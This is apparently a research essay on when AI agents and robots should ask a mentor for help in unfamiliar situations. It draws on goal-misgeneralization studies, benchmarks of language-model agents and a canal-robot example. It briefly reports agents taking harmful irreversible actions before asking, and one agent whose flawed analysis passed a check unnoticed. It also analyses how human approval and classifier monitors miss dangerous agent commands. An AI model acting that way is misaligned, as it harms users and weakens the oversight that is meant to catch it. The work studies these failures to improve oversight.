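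Finally, two patients' new scans could be identical even though an older scan shows that one patient's spot has doubled in size. A radiologist who saw the older scan would order a biopsy for that patient only. The program sees only the new scans, so the distance between the two cases is zero, and any test based on those scans, however sensitive, must give the same result for both. Plaut and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent observes the whole state. Without that assumption, local generalization fails for every *L*, because *L* times zero is zero. Showing the program the older scan would help.

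### The agent that ran past the coin

*CoinRun* is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In the original test, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent was still good at avoiding enemies and obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end. It had learned to reach the right-hand wall, because that earned the same reward during training. Agents made this mistake less often when some training levels had the coin in a random place.

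In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent would ask for help at the right time. The mentor was a second agent that had trained on levels where the coin had been moved. The first agent played 1,000 test levels and could request the mentor's action at any step.

The researchers tried five triggers based on the agent's choice of action. One fired when the agent gave a low probability to its most likely action, and another when it gave a low probability to the action it had picked. Two more used the network's raw scores for those actions, and the last fired when the probabilities were widely spread. The thresholds came from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than in 80% of training steps.

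All five triggers improved on the agent's unaided score, even when it asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed since training. Late help is still useful in a game where the mentor can turn back, but it would be no use to the canal robot if the robot asked only once it had reached the water's edge.

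Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns what typical training observations look like and gives a high score to anything far from them. On raw images it barely beat the action-based triggers, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features, the numbers its network computes from each image. But asking at random worked about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the action-based triggers.

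To find out why, the researchers trained two request rules directly on the test levels, which a developer could not normally do. Both rules led to better results than the mentor achieved alone, so the agent's requests could have been timed much better. With the rule that used raw images, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that used the agent's internal features, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it seemed to ask near ledges. Those features probably did not represent the coin at all, because the agent had never needed it to earn its reward. If so, any measure of similarity built on them would also miss the coin's absence.

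Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up in which the mentor, once asked, keeps control for the rest of the level. Neither Deep SVDD nor a group of networks did better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The two best methods were asking when the highest action probability was low and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The gains were moderate. Average scores were all between 8 and 10, even without help, presumably because an agent running to the wall often touches the coin on its way.

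The fixed probability works well because levels last longer when the agent has missed the coin. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one request for help is 18% in a 20-step level and 87% in a 200-step level. Plaut points out that this helps only because reaching the wrong goal in CoinRun is harmless.

### Detectors in other environments

CoinRun could have been an unusually hard case, since the only change is the position of a small yellow object. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, therefore built YRC-Bench, a set of 19 environments that includes grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Each agent had mastered its training tasks and then faced changed ones, with help available from an expert program it had never worked with. The researchers compared more than 2,600 request rules produced by 23 methods. The score was the reward minus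 a penalty for each step of help, combined over a range of penalty sizes.

No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a suitably chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Triggers based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten. Danesh and colleagues also tested whether poorly chosen thresholds explained the poor results. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most environments, but learning a more flexible rule under those conditions improved performance greatly in ten. As in CoinRun, rules that could use the raw observations usually did better (in 15 of the 19 environments) than rules that had only the agent's internal information.

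A single score of this kind can't distinguish an agent that misses dangerous states from one that wastes the expert's time. The query rates in *When to ASK* (2026), by Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, make the difference clearer. The agent crosses a frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice, and can ask a language model for its next move. To measure the agent's uncertainty, the system runs the agent's network 100 times, switching off a random selection of units each time. It queries the language model if the results are too varied or too indecisive.

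An agent trained on 8×8 maps almost always failed on smaller ones. With a 32-billion-parameter helper, its average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1 on 4×4 maps and 0.58 on 7×7 maps. But it asked for help at every step on these maps, so although it never missed a new state, it wasn't choosing when to ask. With helpers of 3 or 7 billion parameters, it also asked at every step, and its reward stayed at zero. On new 8×8 maps, the agent with the smallest helper asked on 59% of steps, but the answers almost never changed its action and its reward didn't improve.

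*ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) looked at places that appear identical. One agent had to cross a 19×19 grid of four rooms while seeing only a 7×7 area. It reached the goal in 53% of 100 test runs. Letting it ask a small language model about the current view raised this only to 54–55%, although it asked on about a third of its steps. When the language model also received a map of the explored area and a record of earlier moves, success rose to 70%, and the agent asked on a fifth of its steps.

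The extra memory improved the helper's answers, but the agent still used only its current view to decide whether to ask. This can sometimes detect an ambiguous view, because if the same view called for different actions during training, the agent will probably divide its probability between them and ask for help. But if two situations look the same and only one came up in training, the agent is likely to be confident in both. For example, if a door has moved since training, the agent may still see a familiar corridor and follow its old route.

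### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

Most tests of language-model agents leave out information that the task requires, so the agent has to notice that it doesn't know enough. This is similar to noticing that a physical state is new, though not quite the same.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, added 1,131 gaps to 300 database and software tasks, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that never defines "quick". An agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about one of these gaps. In the table, a question is needless if it matched none of the gaps, so some needless questions may be sensible ones that the researchers hadn't anticipated.

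| Model | Gaps missed, databases | Needless questions, databases | Gaps missed, software | Needless questions, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

The models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they were given the missing information, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for it. Asking everything at the start would not have been enough, because Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps in these tasks from the task description alone, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

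Timing matters even more when an action is hard to undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one small change that makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the original version and refuses or asks in the changed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Some agents recognised the problem only after causing harm. When a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, these agents cancelled the flight and then reported that no suitable seat existed.

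Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gave computer-using agents requests from simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. These omissions were most common in requests for information, where GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. On the same task, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five did worse.

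*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask about what matters. Its 43 planning tasks hide some facts that would change the best plan and some similarly worded facts that would not. Agents uncovered 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of the irrelevant ones, so they missed about half or more of what they needed and showed little sign of being able to tell the two kinds apart. In 79 further sessions with real people, replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a simulated user. Tests with simulated users therefore probably overstate how useful asking is.

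Agents can learn to do better. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for relevant questions, and it found more gaps and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. Telling the agent when to stop is simpler. Plaut reports an experiment with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks. A prompt listing situations that required quitting raised average safety scores by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't test a prompt that only urged caution, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain.

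### What random queries add

An agent that asks at random doesn't have to notice anything. Suppose a dangerous kind of state appears *k* times, and the agent queries each step independently with probability *p*. The state escapes every query with probability

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 20, the chance of no query is about 82%. For a 95% chance of at least one query in 20 appearances, *p* would have to be about 0.14. At one decision per second, that means about 500 queries an hour instead of 36.

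How a mentor's answer helps the agent depends on why the agent missed the state. If all of the cautious imitator's models had assigned the answer a probability near zero, the developer would learn that the list of models was inadequate. With identical X-rays, one answer could mislead the program, but two different answers would show that the image isn't enough to decide. The program could then ask whenever it received that image.

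The algorithm from Plaut and colleagues already includes random checks. In the one-dimensional example with a million steps, it checks about 3% of them, so a state that appears 20 times is never checked slightly more than half the time. If the algorithm checks the 3.1 mm spot, it lowers the weight of every policy that chose "ignore". Once "biopsy" becomes the tentative action, the program asks the radiologist unless they have already chosen a biopsy for a nearby spot.

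These calculations assume that the agent survives long enough to ask, but a query made after the first irreversible error is useless. Suppose one answer is enough to make the agent safe in this kind of state from then on, and each earlier visit without a query ends in catastrophe with probability *h*. If the state keeps coming up, the chance that a query comes before the catastrophe is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*).

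With *p* = 0.01, this probability is 91% if *h* is 0.1%, 50% if *h* is 1%, and 9% if *h* is 10%. If the canal robot ends up in the water on half of its unaided visits to the edge, the operator's first answer has only about a 2% chance of coming in time.

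## What happens when neither the agent nor the mentor notices?

Suppose the operator has taught the canal robot to pull onto the flat grass beside the path whenever a cyclist needs to pass. In a hot August, duckweed covers the canal and looks just like grass on the robot's camera. If the robot doesn't ask for help, it drives into the water. Asking a competent mentor would solve the problem if the robot had simply missed a request it should have made, but here the operator sees the same green picture and tells it to pull over as usual. An obviously strange picture might make the operator careful, but this one looks ordinary.

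### Two harms and no regret

Suppose a company runs a fleet of these robots, and 100 of them each meet one novel state. In 20 of those states, the habitual action causes harm. 95% of the time, a robot notices that its state is new and asks the operator. Otherwise it takes the habitual action. The operator notices 90% of the time, whether answering a robot or driving. An operator who notices that the state is new acts safely, but otherwise takes the habitual action.

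If the operator had driven all 100 robots, we would expect 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 harms. If the robots drive, and their misses are independent of the operator's, harm can happen in two ways:

- The robot doesn't notice, which causes 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 harms.
- The robot asks but the operator doesn't notice, which causes 20 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 1.9 harms.

The total is 2.9, so the regret is 0.9 harms. Now suppose the robots fail to ask only when the operator would have made the same mistake. The expected number of harms is then 2.0, the same as if the operator had driven, so the regret is zero.

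The last column of the table shows a different design, in which the operator watches every robot all the time and a warning from either the operator or the robot is enough to ensure a safe action.

| Where the misses fall | Harms when robots defer | Regret | Harms if one warning is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The robots' misses are all among the operator's | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
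| Never in the same state | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Regret is lowest when the robots share the operator's blind spots, which is also when they least help the operator notice danger. So low regret could mean either that the robots are good at noticing danger or that they miss the same dangers as the operator. The deferring design also wastes warnings, since in 1.9 of the 2.9 harms in the first row, the robot had noticed that something was new and the operator told it to carry on.

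None of this contradicts Plaut and colleagues' bounds on regret, which can hold while robot and operator both drive into duckweed.

### Why they might miss the same things

If the agent learned from the mentor, their misses are unlikely to be independent. A developer might train the robot's novelty test on pictures that the operator marked as unusual. An operator who has never thought about duckweed won't mark any pictures of it, so the robot won't learn to flag them. Similarly, as the cautious imitator's models get better at predicting the operator, their predictions also agree on the operator's predictable mistakes, so the imitator has no reason to ask about duckweed.

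Agent and mentor may also rely on the same display. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that tested AI agents on data from videos of fruit flies. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher had a good independent check, since a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate. But the legs still appear to alternate when the labels are one frame out, so a person looking at the graph could easily miss the error too.

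In other cases, each step looks ordinary and the harm comes from the whole sequence. Suppose the robot saves time by cutting the same corner across the bank on every trip. Each crossing wears away a little soil, and on the 500th the bank collapses. The operator could have watched all 500 crossings without seeing any difference from one to the next.

### Dangers that the mentor avoids without recognising them

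Cohen and Hutter raise this problem for designs in which a mentor watches an agent and intervenes. We might trust a mentor not to cause a failure by accident because reaching it takes a complicated sequence of actions. But that complexity may also prevent the mentor from recognising the sequence when an agent starts on it.

For example, suppose the robot falls in only after ten particular choices in a row, and the operator makes each of them one time in ten. An operator driving alone would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts, but an agent looking for a faster route might complete it on purpose. If the agent asks for permission at every step, the operator sees a choice they sometimes make themselves and allows it. The operator's excellent driving record shows that people rarely complete the sequence by chance, but it is no evidence that they would notice an agent doing so.

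How much this matters depends on what the agent is trying to do. The cautious imitator would complete the sequence at most about once in ten million attempts, as long as it retains the true model. A reward-seeking agent has no such limit unless something else imposes one. Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on worst-case planning rather than on the mentor recognising danger, but it could still make nine of the ten choices and leave the tenth to the operator.

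Cohen and Hutter make this argument in a single remark and don't estimate how common such sequences are. The argument is weaker when the last few steps look dangerous and the mentor can still reverse them. An operator who sees cracks in the bank after 490 crossings can close the short cut, but to see them the operator has to look at the bank and not just at the next request.

### Early attempts to map blind spots

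In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues tried to predict where an agent would make mistakes it couldn't see. Their agents trained in simulators that left out something important. A simulated road might have no ambulances, so a car trained there would treat a real ambulance like any other vehicle. Several real situations can therefore look like the same state to the agent, and they called that state a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of them.

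Under this definition, one bad report proves that a state is a blind spot, but a blind spot can still receive many good reports. If 5% of the green surfaces that look like grass are really duckweed, the chance that 20 reports about them are all good is 36%. The researchers therefore estimated how reliable the reports were, then trained a classifier to predict blind spots from features the agent could observe.

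In a game about catching fruit, where some fruit was bad but the agent couldn't tell which, two kinds of feedback gave very different results. With *corrections*, a teacher watched the agent act and interrupted it when an action was unacceptable. With *reviewed demonstrations*, the teacher did the task and then judged the choices the agent would have made differently. The researchers scored the classifier from 0 to 1, deducting for missed blind spots and false alarms. When the teacher objected only to serious mistakes, the classifier scored 0.52 with corrections and 0.15 with reviewed demonstrations in states it had not seen before. The demonstrating teacher kept away from bad fruit, so the agent learned nothing about what to do near it.

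In a second game, the agent flew a bird between pipes and could ask for help wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot. The table shows the results with the same kind of teacher.

| How the agent decided to ask | Share of steps with a request | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 12.7 |
| Classifier trained on corrections | 14% | −125 |
| Never | 0% | −316 |
| Classifier trained on reviewed demonstrations | 5% | −373 |

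With reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than if it had never asked. The teacher had judged the agent's first few actions acceptable, so the agent didn't ask there, and those actions led it to fly too high near dangerous pipes. With a stricter teacher, who accepted only the best action, reviewed demonstrations worked about as well as corrections.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that saw the whole situation and knew the best action, so it had no blind spots. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) dropped that assumption a year later. In one simulation, the agent had never encountered ambulances and its simulated human helper was bad at driving near trucks. One model was trained to predict the agent's blind spots and another to predict the helper's, and control went to the agent or the helper, whichever had the lower predicted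 risk. This worked nearly as well as the best possible hand-off rule. Because the helper was also a trained program, the result doesn't show how well the method would predict a real person's mistakes.

The 2019 paper states that its method does not handle blind spots that the agent and helper share. One reason is that the method detects mistakes from differences between their actions. If both would pull over onto duckweed, their actions match, so the method does not detect the mistake.

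The method also estimates how often blind spots occur in a way that rules out shared ones. Suppose the helper makes mistakes in 20% of the simulator's states and the agent in 10% of the states from the helper's demonstrations. The method then concludes that both can act safely in 73.5% of real states, only the agent can in 18.4%, and only the helper can in 8.2%. These add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the method counts no states where both fail. Even if the two models did predict risks of 80% and 90% in some state, the rule would give control to whichever of the agent and helper had the 80% risk, because it has no option to give control to neither.

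### People who supervise automation mostly say yes

The fleet calculation assumed that the operator notices 90% of new states whether driving or answering a robot. People probably notice fewer of them when they supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and that they pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that showing someone a permission request does not ensure that they understand it or consider its consequences. Better agents may make this worse, because people easily become complacent about an agent that is nearly always right, as Passi and Singh point out.

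The best recent figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. It can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

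In these results, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, which left 110 commands that both missed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too. If the misses had been independent, we would expect about 100 commands to get past both. Only slightly more did, mainly because the testers missed most commands whether or not the classifier blocked them.

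The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing manual approval, which it has since done by default for many users. But the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and people would probably do worse with something that looks normal, like duckweed.

Suppose the canal operator notices 90% of new states while driving but only 13.6% while approving requests. The expected number of harms is then 1.0 + 19 × 0.864 = 17.4, compared with 2.0 if the operator had driven. The theorems assume the mentor follows the same policy whether driving or answering, so they don't account for this difference. A system that makes the operator choose an action from scratch might hold their attention better than one that shows a proposal and an "approve" button.

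### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. They may read plans more carefully than individual commands, or they may have more opinions about them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic explains that experienced users stop checking each action and step in when something goes wrong.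 This may be sensible, but it depends on the user noticing the problem without being prompted.

None of these rates measures whether people notice that a situation is new. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 requests and refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether the 30 refused requests were the only dangerous ones or were all harmless, with 30 dangerous ones approved instead. The rate also doesn't distinguish the fiftieth run of a familiar test from a command that neither the user nor the agent has seen before, and it excludes everything the user has told the agent to do without asking.

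Interruptions are similarly ambiguous. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), and some of these cases might reflect a new situation. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

Researchers can measure noticing only in cases where they already know what is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that meets this condition. Participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a silent defect that passed those checks. The researchers recorded where people looked and whether they found and fixed the defect. The silent defects are the closest match to duckweed. A study of shared blind spots would also need to establish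 whether each defect was new to both the person and the agent.

### More mentors, more practice or a smaller territory

A second operator with different experience might help, such as someone who grew up beside a canal and knows about duckweed. Suppose the second operator also notices 90% of new states, their misses are independent of the first operator's, and a warning from either is enough. The expected number of harms then falls from 2.9 to 1.0 + 19 × 0.01 = 1.19. If both operators learned from the same manual and watch the same camera, they could miss the same states, and the expected number could stay at 2.9. Extra operators can't prevent the 1.0 expected harms that happen when the robot doesn't ask.

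The other reviewer could also be a machine. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught most of the commands that people approved, although its misses overlapped with theirs. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Plaut objects more generally that a supervising AI system can itself fail in new situations, which brings back the original problem.

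*Rehearsal* means practising rare situations with the mentor in advance. If it raised the share of new states that the operator notices from 90% to 98%, the expected number of harms would fall to about 1.4. But someone has to think of the situations first. An operator can practise spotting duckweed only after somebody has realised that it might be a problem, and the world can also change in ways that were impossible during training. Having outsiders design some of the exercises would help. The exercises should also come unannounced and late in an ordinary shift, because the testers' performance fell so much after 50 requests.

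The company could instead keep the robots within demonstrated states. If this cut the number of novel states from 100 to 20, and nothing else changed, the expected number of harms would fall from 2.9 to about 0.6. A virtual fence can keep a robot on the stretch of path where the operator drove, but it can't keep ice, floods or duckweed away from that stretch. Letting the robot act only when the picture resembles the recording would not help either, because the duckweed resembles the grass in the recording. And if the operator had demonstrated a single crossing of the bank, a rule that checks one action at a time would not prevent the 500 crossings.

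### When stopping is dangerous

Plaut suggests that an uncertain agent should act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing. If every robot that noticed a novel state stopped, and stopping were always safe, only the 1.0 harms from unnoticed states would remain. But the robots would stop in 95 of the 100 novel states, including 76 where the habitual action was harmless.

Stopping also has to be safe nearly everywhere. If it caused harm in just 2% of those 95 states, that would add 1.9 harms and bring the total back to 2.9. At 10%, the total would be 10.5. The canal has several places where a robot should not stop:

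| Where the robot is | What happens if it stops | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle of a wide, dry path | Nothing changes while it waits | Stop |
| On a lock gate that is about to open | The gate swings out over the water with the robot on it | Drive off the gate |
| Sliding down a wet bank | Its wheels lock and it keeps sliding | Ease off the brakes and steer |
| On a low stretch during a flood | The water reaches it before help does | Drive to higher ground |

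Stopping works on the dry path because the robot can stop there and the place stays safe while it waits. In the other three states, at least one of those conditions fails. A robot may correctly notice that its state is new and still not know whether both conditions hold. The developer could mark safe stopping places in advance and have the robot head for the nearest one, but this works only if the way there is safe and the robot notices the problem early enough.

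Somebody also has to decide when the robot should start again. If it stops beside the duckweed and calls an operator who sees only grass, the operator will tell it to carry on, and the stop will only have delayed the accident. The stop is useful if it gives someone time to find out more, for example by poking the green surface of the canal with a stick.

### Learning from what went wrong

Later review can find mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. One of the fruit-fly tasks in Passi and Singh's laboratory was to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin and passed the check. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they went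 through the agent's steps.

Checking agents' work takes time that supervisors may not have. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A reviewer would have had to read all those messages to check how the agents got the answer.

Review is most useful when the same blind spot keeps causing harm. Suppose the 20 dangerous states in the fleet example are really four kinds of danger that each come up five times, and that the robots and the operator each either always or never notice a given kind. Without review, the expected number of harms is still 2.9. If the company investigates the first harm of each kind and fixes the cause before that kind comes up again, the expected number falls to 4 × 0.145 = 0.58.

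Those first harms still happen, so this works better for a fleet than for a company with one robot. It also requires the company to recognise harm and identify its cause correctly. A robot's disappearance into the canal is easy to trace, but each crossing of the worn bank looks like a successful delivery until the bank collapses. Investigating near misses could catch some dangers before they cause harm, if the reviewer knows enough to recognise that a robot parked a few centimetres from a green, level surface was nearly in the water.
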